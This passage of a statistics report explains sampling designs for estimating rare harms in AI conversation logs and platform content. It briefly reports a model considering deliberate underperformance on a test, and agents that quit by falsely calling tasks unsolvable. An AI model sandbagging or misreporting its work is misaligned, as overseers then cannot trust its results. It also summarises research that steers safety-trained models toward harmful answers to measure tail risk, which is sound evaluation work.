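Hesterberg generally uses shares between 0.1 and 0.5, and recommends larger ones when there are many quantities to estimate. This favours the upper end of that range for a sample meant to answer questions that aren't yet known. In the normal-variable example, a small share prevents most of the damage.

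| Share of draws from the original distribution | Variance for the 1% tail | Variance for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 times smaller | 1,433 times larger |
| 10% | about 33 times smaller | about 4 times larger |
| 50% | about 19 times smaller | about 1.2 times larger |

Hesterberg developed the method while working on an electric utility's oil stocks, worth about $200 million. To decide how much oil to hold at the start of winter, the utility ran simulations in which shortages occurred about 0.3% of the time. In a simplified version of the model, Hesterberg drew half the simulated winters from the ordinary distribution and half from a mixture of seven bad-winter scenarios. With the best estimator, this sampling scheme was about 238 times as efficient as ordinary simulation for estimating the expected cost of shortages, and roughly as efficient for most of the other quantities.

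### Combining the two halves

If a company draws the uniform and risk-based halves separately, it should weight each sampled conversation by the inverse of its combined chance of selection, whichever half it came from. A low-scoring conversation has a chance of about 1/2,000 in the uniform half and 1/6,000 in the risk-based half, or about 1/1,500 overall, so it counts as about 1,500 conversations.

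Estimating the total from each half and averaging the two estimates would also be unbiased. However, the standard deviation for class A would be about 734 instead of 315, because the estimate from the uniform half is very noisy.

Computer graphics researchers call the combined version the balance heuristic. Eric Veach developed it to simulate how light travels through a scene. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) notes that the citation for Veach's technical Oscar included this family of methods.

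The factor of 1/a limits a mixture's variance relative to that of a uniform Poisson sample, but a uniform sample of fixed size is much more accurate for common classes. He and Owen bound the mixture's variance by 1/a times the variance of the fixed-size uniform sample, plus an extra term that depends on the square of the class's prevalence. The extra term is negligible for a class that makes up one in a thousand records. For a class that makes up 90% of the log, the bound with a = 1/2 is 11 times the variance of the fixed-size uniform sample.

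A ratio estimate based on the log's known size removes the problem in large samples. *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2000) goes further, correcting the estimate with the known properties of each design in the mixture. He and Owen explain that the corrected estimate's variance is no higher than the best single design would achieve with its own share of the draws. Nobody needs to know in advance which design will be best, and the answer can differ from question to question.

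### One sample for several scores

A company may have several risk scores, for example one for cyberattacks and one for self-harm. *Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling* (Cohen, 2015) shows how to draw one sample that serves all of them, with fewer reviews than separate samples would need. For each unit, the method calculates the inclusion probability that each score's separate sample would use, then takes the largest. Under Poisson sampling, raising a unit's inclusion probability never increases the variance, so the combined sample is at least as accurate for each score as a separate sample would be.

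In Cohen's example, ten records have values from 1 to 220. An analyst wants to estimate their total, the number of records with a value of at least 10, and the total after capping every value at 5. Three separate samples would together contain 8.29 records on average, whereas the combined sample contains 4.68. The size of this reduction depends on how similar the scores are, and there is no reduction if they select entirely different records.

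A uniform sample can be one of the objectives. To match both the 400/300/300 split and a uniform sample of 1,000, the company would use probabilities of 1/25, 1/300 and 1/1,000 for the three bands. This requires 1,600 reviews instead of the 2,000 needed for two separate samples. If the company can do only 1,000 reviews, dividing every probability by 1.6 gives standard deviations of about 307 for class A, 695 for class B and 1,265 for class C. These are close to those of the half-and-half mixture, and each class's variance is at most about 1.6 times its variance under the better of the two original designs for that class.

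Cohen also considers a sample that works for every quantity that never falls as the score rises, including counts and the number of units above any cut-off. The unit with the ith-highest score has probability k/i of selection, capped at 1, where k is the size of the dedicated samples to be matched. For a million conversations with different scores, matching the accuracy of a dedicated sample of 1,000 for each quantity would take about 7,900 reviews. With only 1,000 reviews, the accuracy would match that of dedicated samples of about 98. A company with a small budget should therefore design its sample around a few scores and draw part of it uniformly.

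Falorsi and Righi (2016) choose inclusion probabilities that minimize survey cost while meeting accuracy targets for many variables and groups at once. Their method requires a list showing which units belong to which groups. A company could use it to set targets for languages or products, but not for a class that nobody has defined yet.

### Changing the probabilities as labels arrive

The first few hundred labels can reveal that a score is badly calibrated. Adaptive importance sampling uses each label to improve the probabilities for the next draw.

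Marchant and Rubinstein developed a method called OASIS for checking software that matches records across databases, such as two shops' listings of the same product. True matches are extremely rare among all the possible pairs. One of their datasets has 4.4 million pairs and only 1,300 matches. They wanted to estimate the software's F-measure, which combines the share of its claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches that it finds. OASIS works as follows:

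1. Sort the pairs into strata by similarity score, typically 30 to 60 of them, and guess the share of matches in each from the scores.
2. Calculate the sampling probabilities that would be best for the F-measure if the current guesses were right.
3. Mix in a small share of uniform sampling.
4. Draw a pair, ask a person to label it, and record the probability used.
5. Update the guess for that pair's stratum and return to step 2.

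The uniform share is essential because the software may wrongly predict that a stratum has no matches. The optimal probabilities calculated from that prediction can fall to zero there. Nobody would then read the records that could correct the error, and the estimate might never approach the true value.

In tests on six datasets, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods for the same accuracy. The reduction was largest on a dataset with more than 3,000 non-matches for every match.

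Staff can still use an adaptive sample to estimate the total of a quantity defined later. Each draw's probabilities depend only on earlier labels, so dividing the drawn record's value by its probability of being drawn at that step gives an estimate of the total that is right on average. The staff then average these estimates over all the draws. They need the probability that applied at the time of each draw, because the final settings would give the wrong weights.

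The drawback is higher variance for some classes. Suppose the first question is about a class whose 1,000 members all have high scores, so the software eventually allocates 90% of the budget to the high band and 10% to a uniform sample. If it used those settings throughout, the count of the first class would have a standard deviation of about 100. For class C, the standard deviation would be about 3,160, more than three times that of a fully uniform sample, and the staff would find no cases in 90% of samples.

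A changed question also affects how to combine rounds of adaptive sampling. Weighting each round by its estimated precision is risky with rare events, because a round with no cases appears perfectly precise. Owen and Zhou (2020), in *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, recommend fixed weights proportional to the square root of the round's number, so the fourth round counts twice as much as the first. If the variance falls steadily from round to round within the range they consider, the variance of the combined estimate is at most 9/8 of the lowest achievable. For a new question, however, later rounds may be worse than earlier ones because the sampling was adapted to the old question, and the rule would then give the most weight to the worst estimates.

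A company that wants to keep its sample for later questions could fix the uniform share of the budget at, say, half and let the software adjust the rest.

### Generating new outputs

Importance sampling can also estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer that it has never given before. This involves generating new outputs instead of reading a log.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that testing each question once can be misleading. They put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse such requests, and generated 10,000 answers to each question. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share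 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Generating 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers built an unsafe version of each model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They generated answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. For example, if 50 of 500 answers are harmful and their weights average 1/1,000, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original model is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000.

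The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This is good evidence that the method is accurate for moderately rare harms. The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only once on average among 10,000 answers. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion.

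The researchers also used a form of defensive mixture, mixing the original model back into the unsafe one. They did this separately for each token (a word or part of a word), so the simple 1/a guarantee doesn't apply. With an equal mix over 10 tokens, the correction for an answer could reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer would have limited it to 2.

The result is a probability of harm for each question. To estimate how many harmful answers a company's users received, someone would also need to know how often users asked each question and in what words. The wording matters because the chance of harm sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude when Angell and colleagues used another model to rephrase the questions. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in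 a million to 19%. The 313 questions came from a benchmark, and the researchers suggest modelling everyday prompts as future work.

A company could combine the two kinds of sampling. It could draw questions from its log with known inclusion probabilities, estimate the risk of a harmful answer to each, divide each estimate by that question's inclusion probability, and add the results. The total would estimate the expected number of harmful answers if the model answered every logged question again. The number users actually received could be different, and the company could only determine it from the logged answers. If 1,000 questions each had a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer, the expected number would be one, but there would be a 37% chance that the log contained none.

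Later work raises doubts about whether steered models produce a representative range of failures. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion answers from a small model to collect genuine examples of rare behaviours, then tested how closely other methods could reproduce them. No method was both efficient and faithful. Prompting and steering took little compute but stopped improving, while fine-tuning on genuine examples caught up only after about a million model calls.

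The benchmark used one very small model and behaviours that a text search could detect, such as switching into Chinese, so it doesn't show that the earlier estimates of harm were wrong. But if an unsafe model almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model can give, most runs will underestimate the risk, just as most samples drawn using a poor risk score contain no case of class C.

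## Which later classes can be counted, 2015 to 2026

Auditors can use a sample with known inclusion probabilities to estimate totals for many classes that nobody had in mind when the staff drew it, but not for all. Some classes can't be estimated because of how the staff drew or stored the records. An estimate can also be badly wrong because of how somebody came up with the class. This second problem is harder to notice, and researchers have studied it intensively only since about 2015.

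### A known chance for every possible member

Every possible member of the class must have had a positive chance of selection, and companies can easily break this condition when they clean up the log before sampling. Dubois and colleagues built a database of 1,247 transcripts of AI agents attempting security challenges, and their software kept only the runs marked as complete. This was reasonable for a study of refusals. But if somebody later asked how often an agent had crashed the machine it was working on, many of the relevant runs would have ended early and had no chance of entering the database. No reweighting could account for them.

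The staff can still estimate the number of class members in the part of the log they sampled. If they know how many units they left out, they can also bound the total. For example, if software discarded 5,000 incomplete runs and the estimate for the remaining runs is 2,000, the total is between 2,000 and 7,000, before allowing for sampling error. Giving units no chance of selection doesn't bias the estimate if those units can't belong to the class. For example, staff who sampled only Portuguese conversations can estimate the total for any class that consists entirely of Portuguese conversations.

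The staff should take each unit's inclusion probability from the stored record, not from its current risk score, because companies retrain their classifiers, which can change the scores. Under the 400/300/300 split, a sampled conversation with a low score counts as 3,000 conversations. If a newer classifier gives it a high score and an analyst calculates its inclusion probability from that score, she will count it as only 25.

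The recorded chance of selecting an item must also be the true one. Thorup gives an example of a method that seems to sample uniformly but doesn't. The log has 100,000 consecutively numbered items and 300 outliers with scattered numbers. The software picks the item with the smallest hash value under each of many simple hash functions. Outliers make up 0.3% of the items, but as the number of picks grows, the estimate of their share settles at a value about 70% too high. Nobody can correct this from the sample alone, because the size of the error depends on how the outliers are arranged within the whole set. Using a single hash function and keeping the items with the smallest values avoids the problem.

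### Enough information to decide who belongs

The stored record must also show whether the unit belongs to the class. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent may consider deceiving its evaluators and then give the same honest answer as an agent that never considered it. In one case they mention, OpenAI's o3 thought about deliberately underperforming on a test before answering honestly. A company that stores only final answers can't count such cases.

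Some classes depend on more than one conversation. For example, to count conversations from users who sent the same request at least 100 times, the staff must look up each sampled user's other conversations, so those must still be in the log.

The staff can report a range if some records are too incomplete to judge. If a uniform sample of 1,000 from the million-conversation log contains 12 clear members and 8 undecidable records, the estimate is between 12,000 and 20,000.

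Rereading the 1,000 sampled conversations for a new class takes about 83 hours at five minutes each. The staff can save time if the new class falls entirely within an old one. To count refusals to give medical advice, for example, they need to reread only the conversations already labelled as refusals. But they will miss any refusal the first reviewers missed, and a fixed set of categories like OpenAI's may have no category that contains the new class.

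Reviewers must also apply the same rule to every record. When Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal labels, they noticed that some agents had given up without openly refusing, by claiming that a task was unsolvable. They widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases and reran the classifier.

Rerunning it was important because a definition changed during labelling applies to only part of the sample. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 high-risk, 300 medium-risk and 300 low-risk conversations in that order, and widens the definition after the first 700. The narrow definition would then apply to the high and medium bands, and the wide one only to the low band, which makes up 90% of the log. The resulting total would not be an estimate for either definition. Changing the labelling model partway through can cause a similar problem, and Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating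 the whole set-up whenever the model changes.

### Records that disappear

If a company deletes conversations at users' request from both the log and a Poisson sample, the sample remains valid for the conversations that are left, because each one keeps its inclusion probability. It is harder to learn what happened last year if that includes conversations users have since deleted.

People are unlikely to delete conversations at random. If 1,000 conversations contained embarrassing health advice and users have deleted half of them, the estimate will average 500. The company can at least measure how much is missing if it is allowed to keep a blank entry with each deleted record's inclusion probability. Suppose each record in a uniform sample represents 1,000 conversations, and the sample contains 5 members of the class and 30 blank entries. The estimate then ranges from 5,000, if none of the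 deleted records belonged to the class, to 35,000, if all of them did.

### Classes suggested by the sample

Even with perfect records, an estimate can be far too high if somebody chose the class because of what the sample happened to contain. The inverse-probability estimate is unbiased only if the class would have been the same whichever sample the staff had drawn.

*How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty in experiments where researchers invent categories after reading people's written answers. If the researchers had assigned people to groups differently, they would have read different answers and might have invented different categories. Without further assumptions, the researchers can't even define the bias of their estimate.

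A class that comes from outside evidence doesn't have this problem. The signature of the Slammer worm would have been the same whatever traffic the engineers had sampled. The same is true of a class suggested by a news report, a list of stolen accounts or a user's complaint.

Suppose a reviewer reads a uniform sample of 1,000 conversations from the log of 1,000,000. In one of them, the model invents a safety recall of a real brand of baby milk, and she asks how many conversations in the log are like it. Her estimate will be at least 1,000, even if this is the only one. If somebody had defined the class in advance, and the log contained only this one case, 999 out of every 1,000 samples would have given an estimate of zero and the other would have given 1,000, so the estimates would have averaged 1, the true count. But the reviewer asks the question only when her sample contains the case,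 so she never gets the estimates of zero that would bring the average down to 1.

If a class has m members and one particular member is in the sample, the estimate averages about m + 999. For a class of 1,000, that is about 2,000, twice the true size, but for a class of 100,000 it is only about 1% too large. With the 400/300/300 split, a low-scoring conversation that leads someone to define a class adds about 3,000 to the estimate.

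Searching many classes for the largest one causes a similar error. Suppose the log consists of 1,000 topics with exactly 1,000 conversations each, and an analyst who doesn't know this estimates the size of every topic from the uniform sample and reports the largest. The sample contains one conversation per topic on average, but some topics have more by chance. The highest count for any topic is five in about 53% of samples, six in 37%, and seven or more in 8%. The analyst will therefore typically report that a topic has 5,000 or 6,000 conversations, when the true number is 1,000. The usual 95% lower limit for five sampled conversations is 1,970, which is also above the true number.

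Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, cite examples from Kaggle, a company that runs data analysis competitions. Contestants can submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a fixed test set. The organisers then evaluate the best entries on data nobody has used. Comparing the two sets of scores often shows that contestants fitted their models to chance features of the first test set.

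### Splitting the sample or drawing another

The simplest remedy is to explore one set of records and estimate from another. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data at random, usually in half. Researchers can read the first half and try out categories on it as often as they like. They then fix the definitions and apply them once to the second half.

If a company splits its uniform sample this way, each conversation in the second half counts as 2,000. For a class of 1,000 conversations, the standard deviation of the estimate rises from about 1,000 to 1,414, and the chance of finding no cases rises from 37% to 61%. The analyst who looks for the largest topic in the first half will still pick one that was overrepresented there by chance, but her estimate from the second half will average about 1,000.

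With a weighted sample, each record's chance of being in the second half is 50% of its original inclusion probability. The loss is especially large for the highest-risk conversations, because those that were certain to be sampled now have only a 50% chance of being in the half used for estimation.

But the exploration set doesn't have to be a random sample. Egami and colleagues note that researchers can develop categories using unrepresentative documents, as long as these are similar enough to be useful. A company can therefore look for new classes in user complaints and in conversations that were flagged or had the highest risk scores, and keep its entire random sample for estimation, which is probably the best use of a small budget.

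If reviewers read the sample in random order, they can also wait to split it until somebody has an idea for a category. Suppose the reviewer finds the invented recall within the first 200 conversations and writes her definition after the 200th. The other 800 are still a uniform sample of the 999,800 conversations she hasn't read. She counts each case among the first 200 once and each case among the other 800 as about 1,250.

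However the staff split the sample, they have to keep to their definitions once they have opened the second part. Egami and colleagues had to repeat a survey experiment for this reason. They had asked 1,299 people how the US government should treat a man convicted of entering the country illegally, and why. They labelled the topics of the answers using the first half, but when they applied the labels to the second half, they realised that some were inaccurate. Relabelling at that point would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 new participants. This time, two researchers labelled the topics independently and agreed on a final set before opening the second half.

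*LOGOS* (2025) automates the same practice. A language model develops a list of categories from one part of a dataset, then applies the list to the other part and may not add to it. A category that appears only in the second part therefore goes uncounted.

Staff should also keep the records they use to refine a definition separate from those they use to check the labels. Dubois and colleagues changed their definition of a refusal after looking at their validation set, then checked the new version against the same set. One such change probably did little harm, but many rounds could make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking labels on transcripts that nobody used to refine the definition.

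If the company still has the full log, it can draw a fresh sample for the new class. This requires another round of reviews, but the staff can choose inclusion probabilities to suit the class now that they know what it is. If the log is gone, the company can sample only newer conversations, which may not answer a question about the past.

Splitting the reviews makes estimates much less precise when each answer leads to another question. If the staff divide 1,000 reviews among ten successive questions, each question gets 100, and the estimated total for a class of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 3,160.

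### Correcting for every class that could have been chosen

Staff who want to use the whole sample for both purposes can widen their margins of error instead. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if an analyst could have chosen any of M classes, and the interval for each has at most a probability β of missing the true value, the interval for the class she chooses has at most a probability M × β of missing it. Her interval can be wrong only if at least one of the M intervals is wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

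The rule doesn't depend on how the staff drew the sample, so it also covers weighted samples of fixed size, as long as the separate intervals are valid. M must count every class that the analyst might have chosen if the sample had been different, so an analyst who examines only one class may still need to correct for a thousand classes.

The next table shows the corrected one-sided 95% limits for a uniform sample of 1,000. The last row allows for any ten-word definition from a 1,000-word vocabulary, which gives 10³⁰ possible definitions.

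| Possible classes | Upper limit if no cases found | Lower limit if five cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,970 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 385 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,700 | 94 |
| 10³⁰ | 70,000 | 5 |

In the example with 1,000 topics, the corrected lower limit is 385, which is below the true size of 1,000. The correction makes it only a little harder to show that a class is small, since allowing for a million classes raises the upper limit less than sixfold. Showing that a class is large becomes much harder. With 10³⁰ possible definitions, five cases in the sample prove only that the log contains at least those five.

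Some families contain infinitely many classes, such as one for every range of conversation lengths. Statisticians can still bound the errors for the whole family at once if it isn't too flexible. They measure its flexibility by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of units for which every subset is picked out by some class in the family. For ranges of length, the VC dimension is 2. Given two conversations of different lengths, there are ranges that include both, only the shorter, only the longer, and neither. With three, any range that includes the shortest and the longest also includes the one in between.

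*Compact Conformal Subgraphs* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for independent draws in proportion to weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample estimates every class's share of the total weight to within α if

number of draws ≥ C × (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/α²,

where C is a constant. The analyst can then choose any class in the family after seeing the sample.

This bound is useful for large classes but not for rare ones. Even if C were 1, a sample of 1,000 would give a margin of about 7 percentage points with 95% confidence for classes defined by a range of lengths, or 70,000 conversations with equal weights. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 conversations, would take about 5 million draws, which is more than the whole log. If the family includes every possible class, no useful bound exists, because one class consists of exactly the sampled conversations.

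Statisticians have extended this theory to the unequal probabilities of real surveys. *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016) covers prediction rules chosen to minimise a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of their error. *Complex sampling designs* (2019) shows that if Horvitz–Thompson estimates for any finite list of quantities have a predictable distribution as samples grow, a similar result for a whole suitable family follows almost automatically. These limit theorems apply to large samples, so they are little help in judging an estimate for a class with three cases in a sample of 1,000.

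### When each question depends on the last answer

Counting the possible classes is difficult when an analyst chooses each new question after seeing the previous estimate. Researchers call this adaptive data analysis. Dwork and colleagues asked how many such questions a random sample can answer accurately in a 2014 paper, presented at a conference in 2015.

If the analyst fixes m classes in advance, she needs a sample proportional to log m to estimate every share within a given margin, so going from a thousand classes to a million only doubles the sample. If she can choose classes based on earlier answers, and the staff report plain sample averages, the required sample can grow in proportion to m, even with a single round of adaptation.

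For example, suppose the analyst estimates the size of every topic in the log with 1,000 equal topics, then merges all the topics with an estimate above zero into one class. On average, this class contains about 632 topics and 632,000 conversations. But every sampled conversation belongs to it, so its estimated size is 1,000,000. If she had fixed a class of 632,000 conversations in advance, the standard deviation of the estimate would have been only about 15,000.

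Dwork and colleagues propose adding random noise to each answer using differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the probability of each possible answer. An analyst who sees only the noisy answers can't learn enough about particular records to build a class around them. With a simple version of this method, the number of questions an analyst can answer from a sample of n records grows roughly as n² instead of n.

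In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues describe a reusable holdout, which combines noise with a split sample. The analyst can read the first part freely, but only software has access to the second part, the holdout. For each class she proposes, the software does the following:

1. Compare the class's share of the first part with its share of the holdout.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 1 percentage point plus some noise, report the share from the first part.
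3. Otherwise, report the share from the holdout with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The analyst learns very little about the holdout when her estimates are already good, so she can use it for an enormous number of questions. But it works poorly for rare classes. If she splits 1,000 reviews in half, the most overrepresented of the 1,000 topics will typically have four conversations in the first half, or 0.8%, when its true share is 0.1%. The difference is less than 1 percentage point, so the software will usually confirm an estimate of 8,000 for a topic with 1,000 conversations.

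With the threshold of 1 percentage point, the proof requires more than 10 million independent holdout records to guarantee 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, and a much lower threshold would require far more. The method may work with far fewer records, but a company with 1,000 reviews can't rely on the guarantee. The problem is greater with weighted samples, because the noise has to hide the effect of any single record and one low-scoring conversation can change an estimate by 3,000.

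Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, explain that no computationally efficient method can answer many more than n² adaptive questions. They also prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any method that doesn't use randomness fail after roughly n questions. Such an analyst deliberately looks for questions that will produce wrong answers. Ordinary staff don't, but they could produce one unintentionally by merging the topics with estimates above zero. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) offers an efficient method whose required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, if the data are spread out enough relative to a known distribution. It isn't clear that conversation logs, which contain many near-copies, would qualify.

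For most audits, the number of rounds of questions, where each round depends on earlier answers, matters more than the total number of questions. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) explains that the best method depends largely on the length of the longest chain of questions in which each depends on earlier answers. When the chain is short, data splitting or a reusable holdout can give smaller errors than methods designed for long chains. If staff read some conversations, write 50 definitions and then estimate all 50 classes, they have adapted only once, so a simple data split is enough.

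### Exploring without a correction

There are good reasons to let staff explore a sample freely. A confirmed case is real however they found it, and it may be all they need to act. Strict rules about which records people may read could also delay the discovery of a serious problem, and that delay would be worse than a wrong estimate of the problem's size.

Uncorrected estimates are also less misleading for common classes. If an analyst picks the class with the highest estimate from 1,000 unrelated classes that each make up 10% of the log, that estimate will be about 30% too high on average. If each class makes up 0.1%, the estimate will usually be five or six times the true figure. An uncorrected estimate can therefore help staff decide what to investigate next, particularly when it is based on dozens of cases.

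The estimate for the largest topic shouldn't be the baseline for judging a fix. Suppose the company sees an estimate of 5,000 for that topic when the true number is 1,000, and changes the model to make such conversations rarer. Even if the change does nothing, a new sample from a similar log the next month will give an estimate of about 1,000 on average, and the company would wrongly conclude that it had reduced the problem by 80%.

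## Harmful content on online platforms, 2018 to 2026

Online platform companies have to judge month after month whether their fixes are working. In its first public enforcement report, in 2018, YouTube did this mainly by counting the videos it had removed, and it still publishes that count. It removed 11.15 million videos from April to June 2026, of which users were the first to flag only 123,855 (Raj, 2026, *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*).

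A removal count can rise because people post more harmful videos or because the company catches more of them, and it leaves out videos that nobody caught. Percentages of removals also leave out what nobody caught. The share of removed hate speech that Facebook's software found before any user reported it rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this figure doesn't show what the company misses. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* mentions leaked documents in which Facebook's own researchers estimated that it acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of removed hate speech and the second is a share of all hate speech.

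### Counting views

YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now estimate prevalence as the share of all views that are of violating content. They sample views, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once, as Facebook (2019) explains. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a violating video that stays up for over a day and gets 100 views with one that gets thousands of views in a few hours before YouTube removes it. The second video probably does more harm.

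Meta has people label the sampled views, and for some violations it samples more heavily where those violations are more common. If reviewers find too few cases for a precise estimate, Meta publishes only an upper limit. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views, but not private messages. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21%.

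YouTube's violative view rate, which excludes spam and livestreams, fell from between 0.63% and 0.72% in late 2017 to 0.18% in early 2021. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, describes how YouTube uses a risk score to divide views into five strata. Barnett applied the method to an invented population with a violation rate of 0.20%.

| Risk score | Share of views | Violation rate | Reviews out of 4,000 |
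|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

This is Neyman's allocation. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample, which would need about 70% more reviews to be as precise. The gain is modest because a fifth of all violating views are in the lowest band. YouTube recalculates the split every day from the previous 90 days' results. The last stratum gives videos a chance of selection even if they are too new to have a score.

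At a rate of 0.18%, violating videos still receive 1.8 million of every billion views, and the NZ Herald noted that YouTube did not disclose the total. Prevalence also doesn't show whether many people saw one violating video each or a few people saw hundreds.

### Pinterest's weights

Pinterest is a site where people save and share images and videos, called pins. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run there every day for over a year. For each policy it measures, software samples the pins people saw that day and a language model labels them. Staff can then break down the prevalence of violations by country, part of the site or age of the pin.

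The software gives each pin the weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the pin's number of views that day, s is its risk score, and ε is a small positive number. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and scores matter. If both are zero, every pin has the same chance. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the chance is proportional to views. Pinterest sets both to 1, so a pin with 10,000 views and a score of 0.5 has about the same weight as one with 50,000 views and a score of 0.1. A pin without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median.

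The constant ε stops any pin from having zero weight. Dobi and colleagues recommend a value below the lowest score observed and use one millionth in their simulations, which is far too small to work as a defensive mixture. With an average score of 0.2, it is equivalent to drawing about one in 200,000 sampled pins by views alone. Raising ε to about 0.02 would draw about a tenth of the sample by views alone, which would limit the variance for any later class to about 10 times that of a sample weighted only by views.

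### Drawing a fixed number of pins from a stream

Pinterest selects the pins with a method that Pavlos Efraimidis and Paul Spirakis published in 2006. For each pin, the software draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates a key, −ln(U)/w, where w is the pin's weight. It keeps the m pins with the smallest keys. This is equivalent to drawing pins one at a time without replacement, with probability proportional to weight. It is the alternative to priority sampling that Cohen and Kaplan tested.

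The two are equivalent because a key behaves like a runner's finishing time in a race where heavier pins tend to be faster. The chance that a pin's key exceeds t is e^(−wt), so if all the weights add up to W, the chance that a particular pin comes first is

∫ w e^(−wt) × e^(−(W − w)t) dt = w/W, integrating t from 0 to infinity.

The same reasoning applies to the remaining pins once the winner is known.

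Pinterest stores the largest key it kept, τ, and approximates each pin's inclusion probability as 1 − e^(−wτ). This isn't exact because τ is the key of a sampled pin. If the software also stored the next key, the (m + 1)th, and used that as τ, the formula would give exactly the probabilities that rank conditioning requires.

The correction requires storing one number per sample. Without it, estimated totals are too high by a factor of about m/(m − 1) when the m sampled pins are a small part of the log. For 10,000 pins, the error is only about 0.01%, and it largely cancels when the staff divide one total by another.

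Dobi and colleagues also give w/W as a shortcut for small sampling fractions, but this is the chance of selection in a single draw and should be multiplied by m. The missing factor cancels in a prevalence estimate too, but a total estimated from 10,000 pins with the shortcut would be 10,000 times too large.

### From labels to prevalence

The estimator is easiest to explain for draws with replacement, in which each draw picks a pin with probability p = w/W. Let Y be 1 if the pin violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Then

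estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y/p) / Σ(C/p), with both sums over the sample.

The numerator estimates the number of violating views and the denominator estimates the number of all views, apart from a constant factor that cancels. With Pinterest's settings, p is almost proportional to C × s, so the weight of each sampled pin, C/p, is almost inversely proportional to its risk score, s, and barely depends on its number of views, C.

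Suppose five sampled pins have scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. They count as 2, 2, 10, 10 and 20 pins, or 44 in total. The estimated prevalence is 2/44, or 4.5%, if only the first pin violates the policy, and 20/44, or 45%, if only the last one does. Because a single violating pin with a low score can dominate the estimate, Pinterest's software flags days when a few pins have a very large influence.

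To estimate prevalence in a segment, such as search results, the staff replace C in the two sums with the pin's views in that segment but leave p unchanged. A pin with 700 views in the home feed and 300 in search contributes to the estimates for both segments. If the logs show the segment's total views, the staff can divide by that number instead of estimating it.

Small segments contribute few pins to the sample. Suppose a country accounts for 1% of views, 0.1% of its views are of violating pins, and the score makes violating pins ten times as common in the sample. About 500 of 50,000 labels would be for pins seen in that country, and only about 5 of those would be violations. The staff would have to combine several weeks of samples to see a trend.

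To compute a confidence interval, the staff calculate e = (C × Y − estimated prevalence × C)/p for each draw. The standard error is the standard deviation of e divided by both √m and the average of C/p.

Pinterest typically budgets 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, which lets it detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence by comparing weekly averages. This precision requires at least about 500 violating pins in each day's sample, many more than an auditor with 1,000 reviews can expect to find for a rare class.

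### Relying on the score

Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to test how heavily to rely on the risk score. It had 300,000 simulated pins, of which 0.5% were violations. A few pins had very many views, and the scores were informative but imperfect. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 pins for each value of γ. The table also gives the effective sample size, with each draw weighted by C/p. The effective sample size for the five pins above is 44²/608, or about 3.2.

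| Score exponent γ | Width of 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 1.9 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 800 |
| 4 | 2.9 | about 100 |

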